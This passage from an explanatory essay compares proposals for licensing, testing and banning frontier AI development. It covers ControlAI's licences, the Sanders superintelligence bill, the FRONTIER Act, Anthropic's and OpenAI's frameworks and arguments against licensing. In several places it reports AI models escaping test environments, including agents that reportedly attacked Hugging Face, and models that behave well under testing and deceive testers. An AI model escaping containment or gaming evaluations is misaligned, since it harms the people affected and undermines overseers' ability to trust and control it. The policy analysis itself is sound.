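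They thought licensing would be justified only for the riskiest AI work, where evidence suggested possible large-scale harm and milder rules seemed inadequate. They thought it might be excessive for the models of 2023. They also worried that licensing would slow safety research, lock in early ideas or protect large companies from new competitors. To limit these problems, they proposed subsidies for smaller developers, frequent updates to the requirements and a waiting period before officials could work for the companies they had regulated.

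### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI, a non-profit that warns AI could cause human extinction, wants a stricter system. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning the AI safety institutes, government research bodies that Britain and the United States were the first to open, into independent regulators that issue three kinds of licence.

| Licence | Who applies | What triggers it | What the applicant must do |
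|---|---|---|---|
| Training | AI developers | A training run of more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Present a detailed plan for reducing risks, including how to shut down a system that becomes too dangerous |
| Compute | Cloud companies and data centres | Capacity above 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second | Track the hardware and check who the customers are |
| Application | Businesses that build on a licensed model | Developing an application, though approval is automatic if it adds no significant ability | Show that any changes to the model still meet the safety rules |

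The compute threshold is low compared with the training threshold. A data centre at the threshold of 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second would need just over three years to complete a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers would therefore find it harder to avoid the training licence by splitting a run among several small data centres. But many more organisations would need a compute licence than would ever train a frontier model. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so a site with about a hundred of them would reach the threshold, and some universities own that many.

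ControlAI would also forbid some AI development even below these thresholds. Nobody could build a superintelligence, which ControlAI describes as a system that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, or a system that can escape its designated environment. Nobody could use AI to improve or develop other AI. Every system would need a safety case, here meaning a robust argument that the system will not use its dangerous abilities. The regulator could revoke the licence of anyone who broke these rules, delete the system and bring criminal charges. A safety board would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown.

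### One training run under ControlAI's scheme

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a rented data centre that has 20,000 H100 chips. The data centre's capacity is about 200 times the compute threshold, so its owner already has a licence and must identify the company before renting it the chips. If the chips average 40% of their top speed, the run will take about 72 days.

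The training run is five times the threshold for a licence, so the company applies for one. ControlAI wants the application to match the commitments that leading companies made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Those companies promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. The applicant might name the risk that its model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon and the risk that it could copy itself to outside computers. For each, it explains how its staff will test for the ability during training and who has the authority to stop the run. It also submits a safety case.

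Suppose the company plans to have an older AI model write some of the training software. The regulator could refuse the application for that reason alone, since ControlAI would not let AI systems develop other AI systems. The company changes its plan so that human engineers write the software, and the regulator grants the licence. European regulators of genetic research have to meet deadlines, but ControlAI does not propose one for this decision, so a slow regulator could delay a sound project indefinitely.

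On day 40, a test shows that the partly trained model can break out of its isolated computer and reach the internet. The safety board orders a shutdown, and the regulator can delete the model and withdraw the company's licence. If the test had found nothing, the company could have finished the run and released the model, because ControlAI does not propose a separate licence for release. A customer that used the model to answer questions about hotel bookings would get automatic approval, but one that trained it further to find flaws in other companies' software would probably have to wait for a decision.

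Licensing therefore relies mostly on the training licence, which requires the company to make its safety case before the model exists. Its best evidence would come from earlier and smaller models, but the training run is meant to produce a more capable one.

### Permission that gets harder to obtain

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes tiers of regulation, with requirements ranging from notification to quantitative guarantees of safety and control before development starts.

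A system's tier depends mainly on whether it is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins might be strong only in intelligence, and its developer could train it without telling anyone. A chatbot that can discuss any subject but cannot carry out long projects alone is strong in two of the three, so its developer would have to register with a national authority before training it. The developer of a system strong in all three would need the authority to approve a safety and security plan. The authority could not permit training that used more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations until countries had agreed to lift that cap. A second cap would limit how fast a finished system could run.

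A quantitative guarantee would set a numerical limit on the remaining risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, uses a benchmark for reactors of less than one case of severe core damage in 10,000 years of operation. A similar limit would give an AI regulator a clear reason to refuse a licence, provided that developers could credibly calculate the risk, which many researchers doubt.

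Aguirre's tiers would leave most AI developers alone, but a regulator would have to place a model in a tier before it existed. A compute threshold avoids this problem because a developer knows roughly how large a training run it has planned, even though it does not know how autonomous the resulting model will be.

### When no licence is available

A licence amounts to a ban if nobody can produce the evidence it requires. Some supporters think this is true of superintelligence and would rather prohibit it openly. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades,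 until adequate safeguards exist. It also raises the possibility that the chance of extinction is only 10%, which would still mean 800 million expected deaths among the roughly eight billion people alive.

In Grace's example of the escaping organism, imperfect precautions only briefly delay a catastrophe, which helps explain why some people prefer a ban to a licence. A regulator that approved superintelligence projects after imperfect checks might likewise eventually approve the fatal one. This reasoning holds only if the danger is extreme and likely to recur with each project. For smaller or reversible harms, halving the risk is worthwhile, and a licence could do that while preserving some of the benefits.

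The choice between a ban and a licence also determines who can later permit development. NIH could lift its prohibitions on some recombinant DNA experiments without a new law. If Congress banned superintelligence by statute, a regulator could not approve even a project with excellent evidence of safety until Congress passed another statute. Supporters of a ban may see this as an advantage, since companies would find it harder to pressure a legislature into relenting than a single agency.

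ControlAI has pursued a ban as well as licences. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* describes a bill drafted by ControlAI, which Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced in the British Parliament in September 2026. The bill would criminalise the development of systems able to defeat or get around the human authorities, to a degree that could seriously damage national security. It covers what a system could do to a government, so prosecutors would not have to compare the system's intelligence with a person's. It is a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law.

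### Earlier bills in Congress

American lawmakers considered several milder controls before 2026. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 framework would have required licences. A later Senate bill, S. 5616, called on the federal government to address extreme risks from advanced AI without shutting out new companies.

In 2025 Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which, according to Congress Docket, covered systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its definition of a developer, according to Congress.wiki, included anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies such a system. Legisletter's *S. 2938* explains that the bill would bar anyone from deploying an advanced system without complying with a government testing programme, which would include assessments by outsiders and attempts to defeat the system's safeguards. Violations would carry a fine of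 at least $1 million a day.

Hawley's bill applied the ban to deployment, so a developer could still train a model before complying. But it required the government to study stricter controls, including containment and even the nationalisation of AI projects.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar went much further, announcing plans on 3 September 2026 to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. They introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, and the House version became H.R. 10538.

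Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the Sanders bill defines artificial superintelligence as either a system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or one that could devise and act on a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. The bill would permanently ban both the development and deployment of such systems.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Axios notes that on the day of the announcement OpenAI released a model called Astra, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term for AI that equals human reasoning. Under the summary's wording, a court might have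 decided that a product already on sale was an illegal superintelligence. A definition that requires a system to outperform humans would be narrower, but courts would still have to decide which tasks count.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or change their own functions. Stan describes the last of these abilities only as a warning sign. The difference matters because chatbots can already deceive people, so a ban on systems with that ability could affect many models that are nowhere near superintelligent.

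The bill would impose a temporary pause on less powerful but still advanced systems, meaning those trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, says the head of the department could later adjust the threshold. The pause has no fixed end date, so a president could prolong it by leaving posts vacant, and Congress could do so by withholding money. The scientists' pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months and did not depend on a new agency.

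Reporters describe the required permission differently. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, writes that advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. Stan says a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell them, and Wilkins describes a permit to work on advanced AI. Roll Call's account, which helps reconcile these versions, says companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

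The bill would therefore license the company through a charter, require it to file a plan for each project, and require approval of the finished system. This is development-stage licensing, because a company without a charter could not lawfully start development. These accounts do not make clear whether a chartered company could begin training as soon as it filed its plan. If it could, the filing would be closer to registration, and the department's main power over an individual model would come at release.

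Companies would have to give the department full access to their data centres and digital systems. The department would monitor advanced models throughout their existence, oversee the removal of dangerous abilities, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. An expert advisory board would assist it. People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Wilkins also mentions ten-year bans on working in the industry. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

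### Who supports the bill, and could it pass?

Sanders told reporters that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic, and could endanger democracy and the financial system. He thinks it is irresponsible to let companies build more advanced products when their own leaders admit they are losing control. Casar presents the bill as compatible with progress because it would not pause all AI, and he hopes the technology will lead to medical breakthroughs.

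Some employees of AI companies support it too. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind, thinks the current path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Their support deserves some weight because they know the work firsthand and might have more to gain from staying silent. But people who sign a statement are not a random sample of their colleagues, so their signatures are not evidence of how common their views are.

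Even some groups that worry about superintelligence have withheld full support. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged another objection, that America should not stop alone while other countries continue. The bill would direct the new department and the State Department to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the domestic pause would take effect whether or not any were reached.

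In September, Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won a majority in the November elections. Representative Yassamin Ansari said that regulation, a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence should be at the top of the party's agenda "on day one". Wu (2026) had already reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives wanted the party's possible presidential candidates to take up the issue. Wilkins doubts that more moderate Democrats will agree.

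The new majority makes hearings and votes more likely, but the bill still has little chance of becoming law soon. H.R. 10538 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome determined opposition. President Trump, whose term runs until January 2029, told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and called its development a race that America must win. If he vetoed the bill, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him.

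## The case for checks during development and a decision at release

A company applying for ControlAI's proposed training licence would have to argue, before training its model, that the model would be safe. Some other supporters of binding rules think this is too early for the main decision. They would let officials inspect a training run, and some would let officials interrupt it, but they would apply the strictest test to the finished model.

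Supporters of deciding at release argue mainly that more evidence is available by then. Testers can attack a trained model, measure its abilities and try to get past its safeguards, but they can't do any of this with a plan. Similarly, the FAA asks for little evidence before a prototype's first flight because the flights will supply the rest.

Supporters of checks during development and a decision at release also worry that a full review of every training plan would delay harmless plans along with dangerous ones. Developers would have to wait for reviews even of models that they never release. If each review took two months, a developer that trained three models in succession would lose six months, even if it released only the last.

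A decision at release comes too late if a thief has already taken the model or an AI agent has escaped from a test. Most versions of the proposal therefore add some control over development, and they differ mainly in how much.

### A type certificate for AI models

*Certified Safe* describes one version in detail, in which a hypothetical Federal AI Administration would adapt the FAA's procedure for approving new aircraft types. The procedure would apply to any model that a developer planned to train with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. No developer had yet trained a model with that many when the study appeared in 2024.

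| Phase | What happens | What the company needs to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | The company discusses its plans informally with the agency | A report of how much computing power it will use; most smaller projects leave the process here |
| Before training | The company submits the design, a timetable, forecasts of the model's abilities, and its safety and security measures | A training authorisation |
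| Training | The agency monitors the run, and the two sides agree on what the finished model must prove | An agreed list of requirements, a plan of tests and a finished model |
| Testing | The company runs the tests; the agency checks the results and repeats some of them | Permission to deploy, with conditions |
| After release | The company and the agency retest the model, and the agency inspects the company | Continued compliance; the agency can suspend or revoke its approval |

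*Certified Safe* includes a development-stage licence, the training authorisation, but a company needs much less evidence for it than for deployment. Before training, the agency mostly checks whether the forecasts are reasonable and the data centre is secure. The scheme might even start without this permit and add it once models become more attractive to thieves.

Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, called checkpoints, and can test each one. The company would have to give the agency a range of expected scores for each checkpoint, and a score outside that range would serve as a warning. Engineers can estimate from the planned computing power and data how well a model will predict text, and from that how it will score on various tests.

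Suppose a company plans a 90-day training run and forecasts that after 30 days its model will solve between 35% and 45% of the problems in a hacking test. The model solves 60%, so the company has to revise its forecasts for the rest of the run. If they point to a much more capable finished model, the company must strengthen its security, and the agency can pause the run if it would probably have refused to authorise such a model. If the company forecast very high scores to avoid this, it would have to pay for strong security from the first day, so it has a financial reason to forecast accurately.

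Under this arrangement, officials do not need to know in advance what a model will be able to do, as long as they notice when a forecast fails. But the forecasts predict test scores rather than harm, so a model could stay within every expected range and still deceive its testers. *Certified Safe* also concedes that the forecasting method may miss abilities that appear suddenly.

During training, the agency and the company also write the list of requirements for release. The FAA's lists are very specific. For example, emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Unusual designs get extra conditions, and the Airbus A380 had 32. *Certified Safe* proposes equally measurable requirements for AI, such as a low rate of harmful answers on a standard bias test, but acknowledges that the first lists would have to be vaguer. Writing the lists while the model trains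 saves time that drug companies usually lose between trials.

The agency would have full access to the finished model, including its weights. It would repeat a sample of the company's experiments, preferably without revealing in advance which ones. If the model failed a requirement, the company could change the model and redo many of the tests, or ask for approval for a narrower use that did not involve that requirement.

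*Certified Safe* supports its choice of aviation regulation as a model by citing the industry's safety record, which it puts at two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That record ended in January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington and killed 67 people. It also reflects pilot training and air traffic control as well as certification. The FAA could write its requirements after decades of watching aircraft fail. The paper counts the lack of a comparable list of requirements for AI among the five main obstacles to its scheme. Another obstacle is that a company might secretly use an unapproved model internally.

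### Conditions for an FDA for AI

Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful. They find that frontier AI only partly meets the conditions that have made approval regulation workable for medicines.

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator can tell what it is approving | A molecule | A model that developers and customers can keep altering |
| It knows which firms to watch | Firms identify themselves to get patents and approval | A few well-known developers, though cheaper methods could add many small ones |
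| Tests can measure the risk | Known harms, such as liver damage, in large samples | No established indicators of catastrophic risk |
| It can see whether firms carry out the tests | Firms register drugs under study, and hospitals and outside scientists take part | Developers document their tests inconsistently and have reasons not to share them |
| It can detect unapproved development | Doctors and insurers make secret sales difficult | Cloud companies may notice large training runs, but some developers are abroad |
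| The industry and professions help with all this | A manageable number of firms, and licensed doctors | Perhaps a few dominant firms, but no equivalent professions yet |

Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of good tests may be the most important obstacle. If nobody in a trial of 3,000 patients suffers liver failure, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The calculation works because liver failure is a known danger, doctors can recognise it, and the patients resemble those who will take the drug later. A tester who asks a model 3,000 dangerous questions and gets 3,000 refusals cannot infer a similar limit on how often the model will answer dangerous questions from the public, because attackers will look for questions the tester did not think of.

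The economist Frank Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where people can list the possible events but cannot give them probabilities. With AI, regulators may not even be able to complete the list. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to regulators' stress tests of financial firms before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They add that an advanced model might learn to behave well during tests and differently afterwards.

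They also warn that requiring a test does not guarantee that anyone will do it. Companies had promised 85 follow-up studies on the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, but five years later they had completed only 26. The FDA has the most influence over a company that is still waiting for approval, which is an argument for putting a veto after the most important tests.

Carpenter and Ezell also give a reason for checking AI models before release. A failed drug usually sits harmlessly on a shelf, but someone can steal a stored AI model and use it. They therefore ask whether a regulator should also approve large training runs or data centres, but they don't settle the question.

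Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that an FDA for AI is impossible. American drug law grew in stages. In 1906 the government could act only after a drug went on sale, in 1938 it gained a safety review before sale, and in 1962 it began to require proof that drugs worked. Regulators might similarly learn what to test for from lighter AI rules, such as registration and incident reports. But drug law took 56 years to develop this far, and its two main reforms followed disasters. They acknowledge that this way of learning could fail badly if society could not easily recover from an early AI disaster.

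### Anthropic's June proposal

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, moved towards supporting stronger regulation during 2026. His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, explains why Anthropic had previously asked for little more than transparency. In 2023 and 2024 it was unclear which dangers would appear first or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have created pointless work while missing the real risks. Anthropic supported state laws in California, New York and Illinois under which developers disclose their safety practices.

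Amodei thought the risks had become clear enough for binding rules after Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. The essay proposes compulsory testing by qualified outsiders for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that did badly, as with aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) notes that the proposal went further than an executive order President Trump had recently issued.

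Anthropic's summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, limits the rules to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations by developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. A start-up below both financial thresholds could therefore train a very large model without being covered. Fines would rise with repeated violations and depend on the developer's worldwide revenue.

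Amodei's essay describes third parties testing the models, while the summary describes an independent evaluator reviewing the developer's own tests and risk reports. A reviewer who only reads reports may miss a danger that the developer never tested for. In the full framework, Anthropic (2026) says it is more confident about some parts than others.

In June, Anthropic proposed that the government be able to block a model's release, but not its training. The proposal included some control of development, since companies would have to protect their whole development environment against thieves and disloyal staff. Amodei wrote that stricter measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but that it was too early to adopt them.

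### The move towards controlling development

By September, Amodei (2026) had gone further, calling in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. The essay also proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has since begun working with some.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law based on five principles. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the essay, frontier companies would have to assess a model's risks when they started training it or using it internally, not just when they released it. Government or licensed private testers could block internal training as well as releases. Embedded evaluators would work much as bank supervisors do. Capability thresholds would stop a company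 from training or deploying a more powerful model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

The remaining principle is a speed limit on AI that improves AI. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. This rule covers internal deployment, which a veto at release cannot cover. It differs from a licence because the company could go ahead after the wait without anyone's consent. But testers and embedded evaluators could use the wait to study the model and, if necessary, block further training.

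These proposals would give the state much of the power over development that supporters of licensing want. The main remaining difference is who has to act first. A company needs an official's approval to start under a training licence, but under a power to block training it may start unless an official objects. A slow or understaffed agency would therefore hold up fewer projects with a blocking power, but it would also fail to stop more of the dangerous ones. The thresholds could narrow this difference if a company needed an official to confirm that its safety had improved enough before it crossed one. The threshold would then work as a licence for the most powerful models.

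Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large, and that companies can build it safely. ControlAI would ban the use of AI to develop AI, whereas Amodei would only delay it.

### What Anthropic did without a law

Anthropic also adopted some of these measures voluntarily. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei proposes for the law. Parekh adds that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, in addition to the dozens already moved.

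Anthropic's biggest sacrifice may be delaying the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

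Because competitors can keep training during the delay, Anthropic may lose much of its lead while barely affecting when the first dangerous model appears. If so, one company can do little alone to slow the field, which is a reason to prefer a law that binds every company.

### Where the federal proposals put the gate

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law in June, eight days before Anthropic's framework. The blueprint would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that already tests some models by agreement with their developers, to evaluate the most capable models before public release. But CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

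In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Fatima Faisal Khan argues that such a test constrains developers only to the extent that the tester has the capacity to run it. The rule would be weakest when developers submitted many models at once. Suppose CAISI had 45 days for each model and two teams that each needed 30 days for an evaluation. If five developers submitted models in the same week, the teams would finish two on time, and the other three could go on sale before the government had finished testing them.

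The FDA also has a deadline for objecting to a first human trial, but it can refuse permission before then or stop the trial later. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer would still make the decision even if a finished evaluation had alarming results. It would have to publish the findings and its response, and might have to pay damages if the model caused severe harm. Khan accepts that this avoids giving a single official the power of a censor, but points out that neither publicity nor damages can undo a catastrophe. Khan suggests that a missed deadline could lead to a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

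In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a broad draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, they then turned one part of it into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and records that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July.

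The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill, would provide for federal oversight of both the "development and deployment" of frontier AI. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, its routine duties are transparency, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. One sponsor, quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, says the bill would cover only the handful of companies that spend heavily on AI research.

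The FRONTIER Act's strongest power is an emergency order. According to a section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), a cabinet secretary could restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could request a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Violations would carry fines of up to $10 million each per day, and deliberate ones would be crimes. A licence requires the developer to show that a project is safe enough to begin, whereas the Act would require the government to show that a model posed an imminent danger. That protects companies from arbitrary decisions, but it may not help if nobody recognises the danger until the harm has started.

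| Proposal in 2026 | Checks before release | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's executive order, June | Voluntary review | None through that review |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | Compulsory government evaluation with a deadline, and periodic outside assessments that include internal use | None |
| Anthropic's framework, June | Testing, independent evaluation and strong security | The government can block deployment |
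| FRONTIER Act, July | Audits and risk assessments | An emergency order if catastrophe is imminent |
| Amodei's principles, November | Risk assessment from the start of training, embedded evaluators, and a wait before a model helps build the next | The government can block training or release |

The proposals also differ on whether federal law should override state law. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new substantive duties on developers regarding catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Anthropic opposes overriding state law unless the federal law is at least as strong as its June framework, and Amodei repeated in November that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could build on. Khan warns that if Congress overrides the states before federal testers have working methods, as OpenAI's blueprint might allow, there could be a period with no effective rules.

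H.R. 9925, like the Sanders bill, will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Parekh expects the argument over these rules to continue in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both houses. The FRONTIER Act probably has a better chance of returning in a form that President Trump would sign, because it has sponsors from both parties and includes no general veto over development.

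## The case for leaving AI development unlicensed

Amodei's principles and the FRONTIER Act would place duties on AI companies before they release a model. Many programmers, investors and policy researchers think such rules regulate the wrong thing. Some would regulate what people do with AI and leave its development almost entirely unregulated. Others accept that developers need standards, but want professions, insurers and private inspectors to set them, as boiler insurers did in Britain and biologists did at Asilomar.

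### The same model in different hands

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, argues that the creator of an AI model cannot prevent every harmful use of it, just as the developer of a web browser or a calculator cannot (quoted in Willison, 2024). If the law made creators liable for such uses, he says, only big businesses with well-funded lawyers could afford to make general-purpose tools. Howard would instead regulate risky applications in fields such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

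On this view, a model differs from a pressure vessel, which an inspector can approve without knowing who will buy it. A charity or a fraudster might use a model that writes persuasive emails, and an inspector who examined only the model could not tell which of them would.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a fraudster who scans social media for personal details, picks targets, writes each a plausible message and exploits the accounts of those who fall for it. A model may help with several of these tasks, none of which is malicious in itself. The crime lies in how the attacker combines them, which is recorded only in the attacker's own software. A model strict enough to refuse the fraudster would also refuse honest marketers. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect refusals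 to stop only casual criminals, and would put the main defences where the attacks arrive.

| Danger | Where Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defence |
|---|---|
| Fraudulent email | Email filters, browser warnings and staff training |
| Attacks on software | Tools that let defenders find flaws first, and rewards for people who report them |
| Biological weapons | Checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and control of dangerous materials and equipment |
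| Accidents with AI at work | Existing safety rules for each industry, and trials on less important tasks first |

They expect the last of these to happen largely without new laws. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it tried to steal them, its owner would switch it off long before trusting it with anything important. Most high-risk industries also have safety rules that apply whether or not a company uses AI.

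### Why they oppose licences

Narayanan and Kapoor argued against licensing in June 2023, a few weeks after Altman endorsed it in the Senate. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they predicted that malicious developers would train models without a licence. A government could watch data centres, but would have to watch ever smaller ones as training got cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Training Falcon, one of the best free language models of 2023, took 384 chips and 60 days. They priced this at less than $1 million, though the highest rental price they cite would make it about $2.3 million. They concluded that licensing would delay the problem by a few years at most.

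These figures are the costs of reaching a fixed level of ability, usually some way behind the frontier. A licence required only for the most advanced models might still cover every company that could afford to train one. It would do less to control older models whose dangerous abilities had become cheap to reproduce.

The 2023 essay also warns that licences would concentrate the industry. If thousands of applications relied on a few licensed models, one security flaw could expose them all, and every employer using the same model might reject the same job applicant. This warning and the claim that nobody could enforce a licence could both be true if honest start-ups obeyed the rule and criminals ignored it. Otherwise, an unenforceable rule should not keep competitors out.

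Narayanan and Kapoor think a licence needs a stronger justification than public spending on defences, because it restricts people's freedom. In their view, a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They do not think estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are enough to justify a licence. Forecasters of AI disasters have no record of past cases, as a car insurer has of crashes, and no precise model, as a poker player has of the deck. Their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

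*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) describes three features of an extraordinary measure. Such a measure acts on predicted harm, restricts people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the case for it must be. By this test, a licensing requirement enacted by Congress would have the first two features but not the third.

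Opponents of licensing doubt that restrictions can work as well for AI as for nuclear weapons, which depend on enriched uranium. Rivals can match the best models within months, so these opponents would use that time to protect schools, hospitals and power grids. They point to fuzzers, programs that search for flaws in software by feeding it many unusual inputs. Fuzzers have outperformed people for years and anyone can download them, yet defenders have benefited because they have deeper access to their own systems.

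Kapoor and Narayanan accept some government involvement with models. They consider voluntary tests before release fairly mild, and such tests could give defenders time to prepare. They admit that American governments have invested too little in the defences they recommend, partly because these defences require new laws, money and cooperation between agencies. Their plan therefore needs a more competent state than the present one, and a common objection to licensing is that it does too.

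Narayanan and Kapoor call the danger of AI escaping human control speculative, meaning that further research might show it to be zero. They acknowledge that if they are wrong, some of their policies could do harm. For example, encouraging developers to publish their models would prevent a few companies from dominating the industry, but nobody could contain a dangerous model once it was published. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that they infer too much from the gradual spread of earlier inventions. But it also suggests that their policies may be right, because slowing defenders would be especially dangerous if AI is unlike earlier technology.

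### Investors and policy institutes

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) states the position most plainly in the title *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. In its recommendations for the federal government's AI action plan, a16z argues that rules on model development do not directly protect consumers. It wants officials to enforce existing laws on fraud, civil rights and competition, and to fill any gaps. It adds that some start-ups have no lawyer on staff, so even a reporting duty could put them at a disadvantage. The firm invests in start-ups and would gain if they avoided such costs. Anthropic's June framework would meet much of the objection about start-ups by exempting developers below its financial thresholds.

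The Sanders bill drew stronger opposition. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) objects that the bill would give the government comprehensive control over advanced computation as well as AI. Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Cato Institute, 2026), written after the November elections, says that the threat of a presidential veto created an opening for lighter rules.

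Howell (2026) makes a more moderate claim in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute. Howell argues that because businesses already use AI widely, managing the risks in their industries is as important as managing those of frontier models, and that developers cannot do it alone. A government could accept this argument and still license developers.

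The idea that existing laws will mostly suffice also has critics. Programmers say quick fixes create "technical debt" because they make software harder to change later. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that governments build up a similar debt when they stretch laws written for other industries to cover new technology. They want Congress to rework its approach and create an expert agency.

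### Harm before there is a customer

Rules on the use of AI apply too late to prevent harm that starts in a laboratory. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No hospital or bank was using the agents, so the rules for those industries did not apply. The attack also weakens the argument that AI will have to perform well on minor tasks before it gets access to anything important, because the agents took access that nobody had given them.

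The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares the attack to the Morris worm, a program that a Cornell student released in 1988 to measure the early internet. The worm spread to about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. The main response was to create an emergency team at Carnegie Mellon University that helped people deal with later attacks. The Foundation fears that banning whole categories of experiment would stifle progress without providing security, and argues that institutions learn what to fix from small accidents.

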